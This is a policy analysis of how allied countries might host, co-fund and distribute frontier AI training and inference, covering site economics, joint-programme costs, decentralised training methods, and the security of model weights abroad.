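A delay is expensive because the site earns nothing until it opens. Electricity matters less than most people expect. On the model's main assumptions, it costs less than 5 per cent of an American site's revenue. It would matter more in Britain, where industrial electricity costs about three times as much.

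Chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 per cent of a data centre's initial cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so cheap land and labour save little. Finland's cool weather, often given as a reason to build there, is worth only about 0.6 per cent of the site's value.

The six-month delay looks oddly expensive next to the one-year delay because the model discounts money by whole years. A slightly longer delay can push the chip purchase into the next year and so appear to save money. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy say this doesn't change the results much.

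The United Arab Emirates ranks first, with a site worth 3.5 per cent more than the American one. The United States is second, followed by Finland and Canada. India is fifth, and Germany is last, behind France, South Korea, Australia and Britain.

Small changes in timing reorder the list. The United States would overtake the UAE if its projects opened nine months sooner, and would fall to fifth if they opened a year later. India would rise from fifth to second if it could build a year faster.

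The UAE's lead is also vulnerable to war. Iran struck two Amazon data centres there in March 2026. An 18-month delay alone would put the UAE fourth. For a prolonged war, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy assume a delay of only one year, but they also assume 20 per cent higher construction costs and an annual insurance premium of 1 per cent of the capital cost. The UAE then falls to sixth, 7.8 per cent behind the United States. For a host in a dangerous region, insurance and construction costs may matter as much as speed.

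The ranking closely follows how long projects take, and the estimates of those times are the weakest part of the model. The authors estimate that projects take 34 months from approval to first operation in Britain, 40 in South Korea, 42 in Germany and 24 in the United States. The American estimate draws on Epoch AI's records of 20 data centres, where sites with their own power took an average of 13 months and those on the grid took 25. The authors raised these figures to 18 and 30, partly because queues for grid connections have grown.

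They had much less data for countries other than the United States, and they report moderate-to-low confidence in the figures for all of them. Their estimate for the Indian grid relies mainly on two projects by one company.

The model also assumes that a data centre earns the same revenue wherever it is. When the authors compared cloud prices in January 2026, most countries were within 10 per cent of one another, but South Korean prices were 23 per cent higher. They estimate that 5 per cent more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5 per cent, more than twice the UAE's advantage. Ordinary price differences could therefore change the ranking as easily as delays could, and South Korea may be a better host than its rank suggests.

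For allies deciding who should host data centres, the small size of the cost gaps matters more than the exact ranking. In the invented example, specialising increased the amount of training by half, but the best real location is only 3.5 per cent cheaper than the United States. Moving data centres abroad therefore saves little while American sites can still open on time. If they can't, allies become valuable as hosts, and the most useful will be those with power available soon.

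On the model's figures, Finland and Canada are good candidates for hosting, and so is the UAE if the region is calm. Germany should probably fix its grid before it offers to host much, because some data centres there wait up to seven years for a connection. Britain's AI Growth Zones aim to cut the wait by up to five years, which could make Britain a much better candidate.

One year's improvement can take India from fifth place to second, so writing such roles into a long-term treaty would be unwise. Companies can instead choose sites one project at a time as conditions change. The model is also more useful for deciding where to run AI than where to train it, because a 100-megawatt site is too small for today's largest training runs.

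### Sharing out the contracts

The savings from paying for one training run instead of several depend on several governments running a project together nearly as cheaply as one government could alone. Multinational projects often cost significantly more, partly because each government wants work for its own companies.

The European Space Agency has a formal work-share rule called geographical return. If Italy has received less work than its payments entitle it to, for instance, the agency may have to choose an Italian firm for a job that a French firm would do for less.

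Partners in fighter aircraft projects behave similarly. The Economics Observatory's *Global defence spending* describes how each wants a share of the advanced work on the airframe, engine and electronics. Partners may also insist on their own flight-test centres and final assembly lines, which add to the total cost.

Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain began developing the Eurofighter combat aircraft together in 1986, and it entered service in 2003. The consultancy Apache iX (2022) explains that the organisers copied the structure of an earlier three-nation aircraft programme, the Tornado, including some of its problems. Leicht expects a new frontier model to stay useful for about three months, so an AI programme couldn't work on anything like a 17-year timetable.

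National companies can also undermine a joint project from outside. Britain and France built the Jaguar attack aircraft together, but according to Apache iX their cooperation later broke down, partly because of pressure from French industry and competition from Dassault's Mirage F1. A joint AI laboratory could face similar trouble from companies such as Mistral if it threatened their business.

Even so, a partner can pay less than it would alone. Hartley counts eight competing types of combat aircraft within NATO. If the countries that make them had chosen one type, they would have paid for research and development once and made more than 2,500 aircraft of the same design at a lower unit cost. In practice, he expects them to insist on collaborating, and work-sharing and duplicate management would use up some of the savings.

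Britain's National Audit Office found the same trade-off. Collaboration can cut each participant's development funding by around a third but can raise production costs, Flight International reported. An earlier audit, in 1991, also found higher production costs in joint projects, according to Davies's study of British defence procurement. The auditors still generally supported collaboration, because they expected the savings on research and development to outweigh the extra production costs.

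The 1991 audit also found that Britain spent about a third of its budget for air equipment on joint projects, but less than 5 per cent of its budgets for land and sea equipment. The main reason was that development makes up a larger share of the total cost for aircraft than for land or sea equipment. The same reasoning favours sharing the training of an AI model and leaving each member to buy its own inference.

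CERN, Airbus and the fusion project ITER offer three ways to organise such cooperation. CERN builds its large accelerators at one site near Geneva, where scientists from member countries work on the experiments. Its members publish their research, so they have never had to divide a product as valuable as a frontier model.

Airbus began as a consortium in which companies in different countries made different parts of each aircraft, and it became a single company in 2001. The old national divisions still caused trouble. Engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse used different versions of the same software to design the A380's wiring, so the cables didn't fit and deliveries fell about two years behind.

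ITER members contribute mostly finished components instead of money, so that each country's industry learns how to make them. Parts from several continents then have to fit together in one reactor in France, and the project is many years late.

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* cites all three as precedents, but acknowledges that AI would need more streamlined governance than some earlier projects had. CERN's single site looks like the best model for training. The Blueprint's plan to give members licences in proportion to their contributions would also help, because a government that receives the model has less reason to demand contracts, although its parliament may still ask about jobs.

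### The square-root rule

Defence economists have a rule of thumb that the total cost of a joint project rises with the square root of the number of partners. If one country could do the work for an amount C, then *n* countries would spend C√*n* in total. Each equal partner would pay

C√*n* ÷ *n* = C ÷ √*n*.

The table applies the rule to a programme that would cost one country $500 billion, the size of Leicht's proposed frontier project.

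| Equal members | Total cost (billion US dollars) | Cost to each member | Cost to each member without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 707 | 354 | 250 |
| 5 | 1,118 | 224 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,581 | 158 | 50 |

With five members, each would pay about $224 billion rather than $100 billion. That is still less than half the cost of doing it alone, but more than half of the total would go on the costs of working together.

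The rule roughly matches the audit finding on development costs. It implies that each country saves 29 per cent in a two-nation project and 42 per cent in a three-nation one, and the auditors' figure of around a third falls between the two. But one rough match is weak support for a formula, especially when applied to a much larger project in a different industry.

Some evidence also counts against the idea that more partners make a project less efficient. Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, compared defence and aerospace programmes and found no evidence that additional partners lengthened development. A comparison of Airbus with Boeing gave a similar result. But their sample was limited, and they measured time rather than cost, so a project that finished on schedule could still have paid for five assembly lines when it needed only one.

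Flight International also reported that cooperation accounted for only 2 per cent of the cost overruns on Britain's international programmes. This figure may leave out some of the cost of cooperation, because an overrun is only the spending above budget, and the budget may already have included the duplicate factories.

A cost of $224 billion per member is probably too high for Leicht's project. His budget already allows for a multinational programme, including $80 billion for political compensation, whereas the square-root rule starts from the cost to a single country. More than half of his budget is for chips and data centres, and Nvidia doesn't charge more for a chip when five governments share it. If the penalty applied only to the other $200 billion or so, each of five members would pay about $150 billion.

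Disagreements could still be expensive if they caused delays, and members could easily lose a year arguing over which country gets the main cluster. At the rate Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate for an American site, a year's delay to 5.5 gigawatts of data centres would cost about $30 billion. The loss might be smaller, because a public programme wouldn't sell all its computing power at market prices.

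A new programme might do better than earlier ones. A witness before a UK Parliament committee cautioned against directly comparing the costs of earlier projects with those of GCAP, the fighter that Britain, Italy and Japan are developing together. GCAP's leaders intend to run it differently and deliver it much faster than the Eurofighter, but they have yet to show that they can.

In an access deal, by contrast, one company makes the technical decisions and can put each task where it likes, so most of these costs never arise. But the ally's engineers may learn little about how to make the model. A government that demands a share of the work on a fighter engine often wants its own industry to be able to build the next one, so some of the money that seems wasted in a joint project pays for that knowledge.

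### Who keeps the gains

Suppose an American developer rents a data centre in Canada and sells its model to Canadian companies. The developer, the data centre's owner, those companies and Canada as the host all gain, but very unequally.

Canada probably gets the least from its role as host. The site's owner, usually an American cloud company, receives the revenue. Most of the initial spending goes to the suppliers of chips and servers. The host country gets construction work, some permanent jobs, payments for electricity, and taxes.

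Governments that compete for data centres can also lose much of the tax revenue from them. India has promised operators a 20-year tax holiday, which could save the owner of an eligible 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars. The company would gain about as much from opening a year earlier, but the tax holiday costs the Indian treasury a lot of money.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy hope that hosting will bring larger benefits over time. Companies near plentiful computing power might adopt AI sooner, and the infrastructure might attract researchers whose discoveries lead to more investment. This is plausible for a country that also has good universities and laboratories. A data centre that mainly serves customers abroad seems much less likely to bring these benefits.

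The companies that use AI could gain far more than the host. How much they keep depends on how many suppliers they can choose from. Suppose a frontier model is worth €10 million a year to a machine-tool manufacturer and costs the developer €2 million a year to run. If several developers offer equally good models, competition pushes the price towards €2 million and the manufacturer keeps nearly €8 million. A developer with no rivals could charge almost €10 million and keep most of the gain.

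An older open model would limit what that developer could charge. If the open model were worth €7 million to the manufacturer and cost €1 million to run, the manufacturer would gain €6 million by using it, so the developer couldn't charge more than €4 million for the better model. A fallback can therefore save a country money even if its companies never switch to it.

The economic case that access to AI is enough depends on developers competing on price. If they do, most of the gain should go to factories, hospitals and other users in allied countries, much as businesses gained from electricity without owning power stations.

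Abecassis and colleagues disagree because they expect gains to accumulate where training happens. The developer with the best model earns revenue that followers don't, and can spend it on the next model. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy describe a similar cycle, in which a better model brings in more customers and gives the developer better tools for its own research. A country that only buys AI might get good value every year and still fall further behind in its ability to make it.

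Tax revenue could concentrate in the same places. Most countries raise a lot of money by taxing wages. If AI replaces some workers and the income goes to a developer in California, the country that loses the wages also loses the tax on them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggest that governments could protect themselves by attracting data centres and local subsidiaries or by negotiating a share of the revenue, though a country with little to offer would struggle to get such terms.

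Profits are easier to share than knowledge. Norway's sovereign wealth fund can buy shares in an American developer once they are on the market, which would give Norwegians part of the profit but wouldn't teach them how to train a model. To learn that, a country needs its own people to train models, either in its own laboratories or in a joint programme that gives them real responsibility.

Over the next few years, most allied countries will probably make more money from using AI well than from hosting it or paying to train it, as long as they can choose between suppliers and nobody cuts them off. The argument for training becomes much stronger if AI soon does most AI research, because a country that only buys AI would then have little chance of catching up.

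## Can training and inference be kept in different countries?

An access deal depends on a model trained in one country running well in another, and this part is easy. A model with one trillion parameters, or weights, takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes each. A link of 100 gigabits per second can carry it from Texas to Norway in under three minutes. After that, the Norwegian site mostly exchanges text with its users.

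A joint programme with several training sites faces a harder problem, because the sites have to produce one model together. Access deals face the same problem, since much of what developers now call training consists of running the model.

### Why training chips sit close together

In pre-training, a developer runs many copies of the model at once and gives each copy different text. At every step, each copy computes gradients, which are the changes to its weights that would help it predict its text better. The copies average their gradients, make the same update and start the next step with identical weights.

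A frontier model is too large for one chip, so each copy runs on many chips that constantly pass results to one another. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe links that carry hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in the same machine and tens between machines in a cluster. Ordinary internet connections are about a thousand times slower than the links between machines.

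The chips also have to wait for one another, so a single fault can stop them all. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

Suppose two sites each hold a copy of the one-trillion-parameter model, and a 100-gigabit link connects them. The gradients contain one number for each weight, so they also fill 2 terabytes, or 16,000 gigabits. Sending them takes

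16,000 ÷ 100 = 160 seconds.

If the calculations for a step take 10 seconds and the chips then wait 160 seconds for the sites to exchange updates, training takes 17 times as long. If the sites exchange updates only every 500 steps, the chips calculate for 5,000 seconds between exchanges, and the same wait adds about 3 per cent to the training time. With more than two sites, a common way of averaging the updates sends up to twice as much data over each link, which would add closer to 6 per cent.

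A faster link also solves the problem. The two sites would need 32 terabits per second to finish the exchange in half a second. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a plan for a much larger network, with 23 sites across the eastern United States, 4,800 km of fibre and 10 gigawatts of power. The network would train a model with 72 trillion parameters and exchange gradients at every step.

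Each link would carry 6 petabits per second, 60,000 times as much as the link in the example. But Epoch estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. Distance hardly matters, because a signal crosses the whole network in 24 milliseconds.

European allies could probably afford something similar over land. Crossing the Atlantic is harder, because each of Epoch's links would need 30 transatlantic cables like MAREA, which carries 200 terabits per second. The one-trillion-parameter example would need only about a sixth of one cable's capacity.

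### Exchanging updates rarely

Sites without such links can communicate less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a method that works in five steps:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains alone for a set number of steps, such as 500.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights, to find how far it has moved and in which direction.
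4. The sites average these differences.
5. They use the average to update the starting weights, and every site continues from the result.

If θ stands for the starting weights and θ₁ to θ*ₘ* for the weights at *m* sites after they have trained alone, the average difference is

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + … + (θ − θ*ₘ*)] ÷ *m*.

Subtracting Δ from θ would give the average of the sites' weights. The researchers got much better models by adding momentum, which makes each update continue partly in the direction of earlier ones.

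The copies of the model at different sites diverge while they train separately, so the result differs from that of ordinary training. In the first experiments, eight workers did as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication, but later results were less favorable. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one node to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5.

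The loss grows with the number of nodes, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 nodes would need six times the compute. An alliance would have perhaps five or ten sites, so the figure for eight nodes is more relevant. A factor of 1.5 would still add $3.3 billion to the $6.6 billion that the Blueprint forecasts for a leading run in 2028.

Newer versions send less data and spend less time waiting. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into parts and exchanges one part at a time while the chips keep calculating. SparseLoCo sends only the largest changes, 64 out of every 4,096, and keeps the rest to add to the next round.

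In Decoupled DiLoCo, Google's latest version, a central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, waiting briefly for the others if there is time. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more text, and a site that breaks down can catch up later. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with ordinary training on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, using eight groups of chips. The two methods performed about equally well at every size.

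Google researchers also simulated frequent failures among 1.2 million chips. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the chips did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training that could continue without the failed machines. Google's announcement gives 27 per cent for ordinary training, but that figure is for a system that can't continue when machines fail. The real experiments used only about a thousand chips.

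Allies would also have chips of different ages. In another test, the slowest group of chips was 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and the researchers added further random variation. When the program waited for every group, it wasted 16 per cent of the chips' time. When it didn't wait at all, the model got noticeably worse, especially at tasks with images. A short wait avoided nearly all of the wasted time and nearly all of the drop in quality.

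The researchers then added borrowed chips for part of a run, to imitate capacity that becomes free at night. Increasing the number of groups from four to 16 during those periods cut the training time of a small model by 38 per cent without harming its performance. Allies in distant time zones could lend each other idle chips.

### How large the runs are

The largest published training run over ordinary internet links produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained it using the SparseLoCo method. They computed for 20 minutes, exchanged updates for 70 seconds, and repeated the cycle.

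For Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues instead divided the model's layers into seven stages, and each participant held only one. The 330 participants used mostly consumer graphics cards and could join or leave at any time.

Google's own test used fewer sites but better connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

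| Run | Parameters | Participants or sites | Measured efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 nodes with 112 H100 chips | 18% of time lost to communication |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants at a time | 5.5% of time lost to communication |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors | 37% less efficient than a central H100 cluster |
| Google's test | 12 billion | Four American regions | More than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation |

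These measurements aren't directly comparable. For instance, the Covenant-72B figure includes idle time but not any learning lost because the participants trained separately.

Covenant-72B answered 67.1 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as much text in its own data centres, scored 65.6 per cent. Covenant-72B's score is good for a model trained by 20 participants over ordinary internet connections, but it is being compared with a model released in 2023.

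The distance from the frontier is easier to see in compute. A common rule multiplies the parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

Epoch's figures imply that training Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations, about a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B used. Frontier models have advanced since then.

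In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that training over the internet was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. At those rates, internet training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch doubts this will happen within the decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies can't gather enough chips, though it is optimistic about the internet connections.

A group of governments could buy far more chips than volunteers could gather, but these runs don't show whether infrequent exchanges work as well for a model with trillions of parameters. Belfield, who would rather put an allied cluster in one place, wrote that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if distributed training advanced.

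Developers already split much larger runs across their own data centres. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, exchanging gradients at every step, and Nvidia tested the same approach on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart. That is slightly more than the distance from Paris to Berlin. Microsoft is building a network to train models across several regions. Google's first Gemini model also used more than one data centre, but Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear.

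*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training on company networks from community projects run over the internet, which have no central control. An allied programme would be more like the company networks, except that several governments would have to agree on decisions that one company now makes.

Epoch expects companies to prefer a single large campus where they can get the power. A network of smaller sites has more links that can fail, needs permits in more places, and might not suit a future training method that requires more communication between sites. But in the United States, requests for grid connections above 200 megawatts can take more than 55 months, which makes several smaller sites attractive. Allies could split pre-training for the same reason, or because each wants a site at home, but this would add cost and complexity.

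### Training that consists of running the model

Reinforcement learning is much easier to spread across countries. A developer might have the model write 16 solutions to the same mathematics problem, score them with a program and adjust the weights to make the better ones more likely.

Generating the solutions is inference, and it usually takes more chip time than adjusting the weights. If all 16 solutions get the same score, the model has nothing to learn from comparing them. The developer may discard them and generate more, which further increases inference's share of the chip time.

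The sites that generate solutions can use weights a few updates old, often two to five, so they don't have to wait for every new version. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes this way for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Generating solutions took four times as much compute as training on them, according to Epoch AI. Prime Intellect trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster, so developers may still prefer one site when they have it.

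Suppose a site in Texas adjusts the weights of the one-trillion-parameter model and a site in Norway uses the model to write solutions. Norway sends back a small amount of text, but Texas has to send 2 terabytes of new weights, which takes about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit link. If Texas produces a new version every 15 minutes, Norway will be roughly two to four versions behind, which is acceptable. The same link would be far too slow for exchanging gradients at every step.

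Norway would then hold the newest weights before the model's release, so a theft there could do more damage than the theft of a model already on sale. It would also be hard to describe Norway as an inference country in a treaty, because the same chips could serve customers during the day and generate training data at night.

Developers also use their own models as coding agents in their research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. That rate can't last long, but it shows how quickly research is coming to depend on inference.

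These agents mostly exchange text and code, so they could run abroad too. Leicht suggests that his joint project could offer to run some of an American developer's agents on its own chips, to encourage the developer to sell the project access. The developer would have to trust the foreign site with its model, and perhaps with confidential code.

### How developers divide their compute

Based on Epoch AI's figures, final training runs made up only about 7 per cent of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on inference, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites.

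Serving customers has since become a larger part of OpenAI's spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* divides OpenAI's 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and inference. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending that year at about $4.1 billion for training and research and $2.7 billion for inference, a 60–40 split. The Anthropic figures come from press reports and the company's projections near the end of the year.

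These estimates classify compute by its purpose. If OpenAI's models write millions of solutions for reinforcement learning, that counts as research and development, even though the chips are doing inference. So inference in the technical sense could be well over half of the total. The earlier claim that American firms use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques probably refers only to training compute, since serving customers takes up so much of the rest.

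This division helps a joint programme such as Leicht's, which would have data centres in several countries. One large site could do the pre-training, while others ran separate experiments, generated solutions for reinforcement learning and hosted coding agents. Some experiments would also need a large cluster, but many wouldn't.

However, permanently separating training sites from inference sites could waste chips. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). If an agreement limited a host to serving customers, some of its chips might sit idle at night.

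Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and the developers may not be able to move that computing capacity to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. An ally that wants to host only inference could therefore write that restriction into its contract with the cloud company.

### Does federated learning keep control at home?

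In federated learning, each participant trains a model on its own data and shares the trained model instead of the data. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) explains that participants combine their models through a central server or directly with one another. DiLoCo is a variant of this method. Its inventors found that it works well even when sites have different data, which would help countries with different languages and records.

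*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* uses a project between GENCI, France's national computing agency, and the University of Bristol to argue that computing centres can share training while keeping "complete control over their datasets and infrastructure". It says the project "proves" that worries about sending sensitive data abroad need not prevent cooperation. But it also says the project "will focus" on techniques for doing this, so it describes a plan and gives no results.

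A French hospital and a British hospital could train a shared model while each kept its patient records on its own machines. The model updates would still cross the border, though, and they depend on the records. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so a partner might be able to recover some of the patient data. If France later left the project, it also couldn't easily remove what the shared model had learned from its patients.

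A country that supplies computers for a shared training run doesn't necessarily control the training, because someone else may decide which updates to include. In the Covenant-72B run, a validator tested whether participants' updates improved the model and selected the ones to use. A government that ran the validator for an alliance could exclude another member's work. A member also might not be able to stop the project by switching off its machines, because a system like Decoupled DiLoCo would continue without them.

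The method behind Pluralis-8B would prevent any participant from holding the full weights. But a member with only some of the layers couldn't run the model after leaving, even though independence was the main reason to join. Pluralis also ran the services that saved the model's progress, so an alliance would have to decide whom to trust with that job.

Keeping data at home brings little benefit in ordinary pre-training, because most of the text is public. If France wants a model that understands French medical records, it can further train a finished model at home, provided it holds the weights. Federated learning is most useful when several countries want one model to learn from private data that none of them will share.

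The table compares the main tasks. The link speeds for pre-training and reinforcement learning come from the one-trillion-parameter examples, except for the method that divides the layers, which Avraham and colleagues tested only on a much smaller model.

| Task | Link needed between sites | Delay tolerated | Weights needed at each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training with an exchange at every step | About 32 terabits per second | About half a second per exchange | Full copy |
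| Pre-training with an exchange every 500 steps | About 100 gigabits per second | Minutes per exchange | Full copy |
| Pre-training with the layers divided among sites | Hundreds of megabits per second for each machine | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | Some of the layers |
| Writing solutions for reinforcement learning | About 10 gigabits per second | Two to five updates | Full copy, replaced often |
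| Separate research experiments | Low | Hours | Only the model in the experiment |
| Running coding agents | Low, mostly text and code | Seconds | Full copy at the site that runs the model |
| Serving customers | Low, mostly text | Seconds | Full copy at the host, none with the customer |

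## Can model weights be protected on allied soil?

Every country that runs a model in its own data centres holds a copy of the weights. The stored copy may be encrypted, but the chips need the decrypted weights to run the model. A thief who gets the decrypted weights can train away the model's safeguards, and the developer can't switch off the stolen copy. RAND, an American research organisation, warned in 2024 that stolen weights would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability" to abuse them.

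Each new host therefore adds a place to steal from. Suppose that thieves have a 2 per cent chance of taking the weights from any one site in a year, and that events at one site don't affect the others. One site escapes with probability 0.98, and *n* sites all escape with probability 0.98ⁿ. The chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

The table uses this formula, with an invented risk of 2 or 5 per cent for each site.

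| Sites holding the weights | Chance of a theft in a year at 2% per site | Chance at 5% per site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 10% | 23% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% |
| 20 | 33% | 64% |

Real sites affect one another, so the table's 18 per cent may be too high or too low. If ten sites use the same chips and software, one flaw may open all of them at once. In the extreme case, where either all of them are breached or none are, the chance of a theft is 2 per cent, the same as for a single site. But the risk can also be higher than the table shows, because a spy agency that fails at one site learns something for its next attempt, and a company with few good security engineers has fewer for each site.

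Sites also differ in security. If nine sites each have a 2 per cent risk of theft and a tenth has a 20 per cent risk, the chance of at least one theft is 33 per cent, the same as for twenty sites with a 2 per cent risk each. An alliance should probably worry more about its weakest host than about the number of hosts.

### Thieves, insiders and host governments

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) examines these dangers from the US perspective. Attackers might steal weights, sabotage equipment, or secretly access an AI system to spy on it or manipulate it. The paper counts foreign intelligence services, non-state groups and a site's own staff among the possible attackers. It treats the host country's legal powers, American dependence on foreign sites, and physical attack as separate problems.

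Some outsiders can rent space in the same building as a developer's servers. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) warns mainly about colocation, in which several companies lease racks of servers in one building. It says colocation accounts for more than 90 per cent of the world's public data centres and about a fifth of computing capacity. A Chinese company's servers might stand inches from an American developer's, and a contractor who comes to replace a part could fit an altered one. The paper gives no example of anyone stealing weights this way. The danger is also smaller at the large sites allies would offer, because one cloud company would usually fill the building.

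Insiders may already have the access an attacker needs. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day of its limited release, according to Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Using a model is less serious than taking its weights, but the incident shows that a developer's security can depend on another company's staff.

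A host government has powers that no thief has. Brookings points out that local law may let the government compel a company to disclose data or change its operations, and that even close allies' laws don't always suit American interests. A court in Oslo, for example, might order a cloud company to hand over a disk. In a crisis, the government could seize the whole site, including the current model, but foreign companies would then hesitate to build there again. Seizure is therefore more plausible as a last resort, perhaps after a developer has cut off service to the country's hospitals.

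Sabotage threatens the host as well as the developer. Someone who secretly altered a model in Norway could make it give bad advice to Norwegian ministries while it worked normally for everyone else. The site can check for altered weights by calculating a digital fingerprint of the file and comparing it with the developer's, but this wouldn't detect a tampered chip.

Brookings considers the risks greatest at sites that help develop models. These include sites that run inference for research, such as a Norwegian site where a model writes solutions for reinforcement learning.

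The paper makes no firm recommendations yet. It opens a nine-month project, funded by Google's charitable arm, to study which assets and workloads could go to which countries and under what conditions. Google has a commercial interest in the answer because it builds data centres around the world.

### What happened in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) notes that Amazon's guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep out intruders and offer no defence against missiles.

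Amazon divides each cloud region into at least three zones, so that the others can take over if one fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the strikes disabled two of the three zones there. Several large banks reported disruption. The zones in a region are far enough apart for a fire or power cut to affect only one, but they are within 100 km of one another, and an attacker can target several on the same day.

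*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that customers in both countries permanently lost data. More than six months after the attack, the damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, and Amazon had not said when repairs would be finished. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal) adds that OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease at the 5-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi. The 18-month war delay that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy tested in their model no longer looks extreme.

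In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). The claim deserves caution because it comes from Iran's own forces.

If an attacker bombs a data centre, the developer loses chips, income and perhaps customers' data, but it still has other copies of the weights, and the attacker doesn't obtain the model. Keeping more copies protects the weights against destruction but increases the risk of theft.

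How a site is used may also affect whether anyone attacks it. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose Bahrain as a target because Amazon hosted American military work there. Amazon declined to comment on the claim. Brookings lists reinforced buildings, underground halls, jamming and air defences as possible protection. These measures are expensive and may fail against repeated swarms of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply. Finland is a safer host than the UAE today, but it has a long border with Russia.

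### RAND's security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It has five levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The report identified 38 distinct attack methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
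|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading states' cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

Developers claim fairly low levels. Google DeepMind has said it meets SL2. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* calls that claim credible but the level inadequate, and guesses that OpenAI is slightly above SL2. The more recent Attack Surface AI commentary puts frontier companies broadly at SL3. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends SL4 for the industry, but this is not a claim that Anthropic has reached it.

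These are companies' own statements and outsiders' estimates, so they are weak evidence. There is even less evidence for hosts, as no allied government or cloud company appears to have published a RAND security level for a particular site abroad.

If the estimates are about right, a leading intelligence service could probably steal weights from a site in Texas too. This weakens the objection to hosting in Norway, but it also means an ally can't secure a site just by copying what American companies do at home.

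Developers are working on stronger security. With advice from security staff at the main AI companies, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of requirements for Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The requirements are meant to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, has proposed a national effort to reach the same level.

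The draft would put weights in "enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only approved software. Each enclave would have to be in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Suppose the limit is 1 megabit per second. Copying a 2-terabyte model would take

16 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 16 million seconds,

or about six months, which gives guards time to notice.

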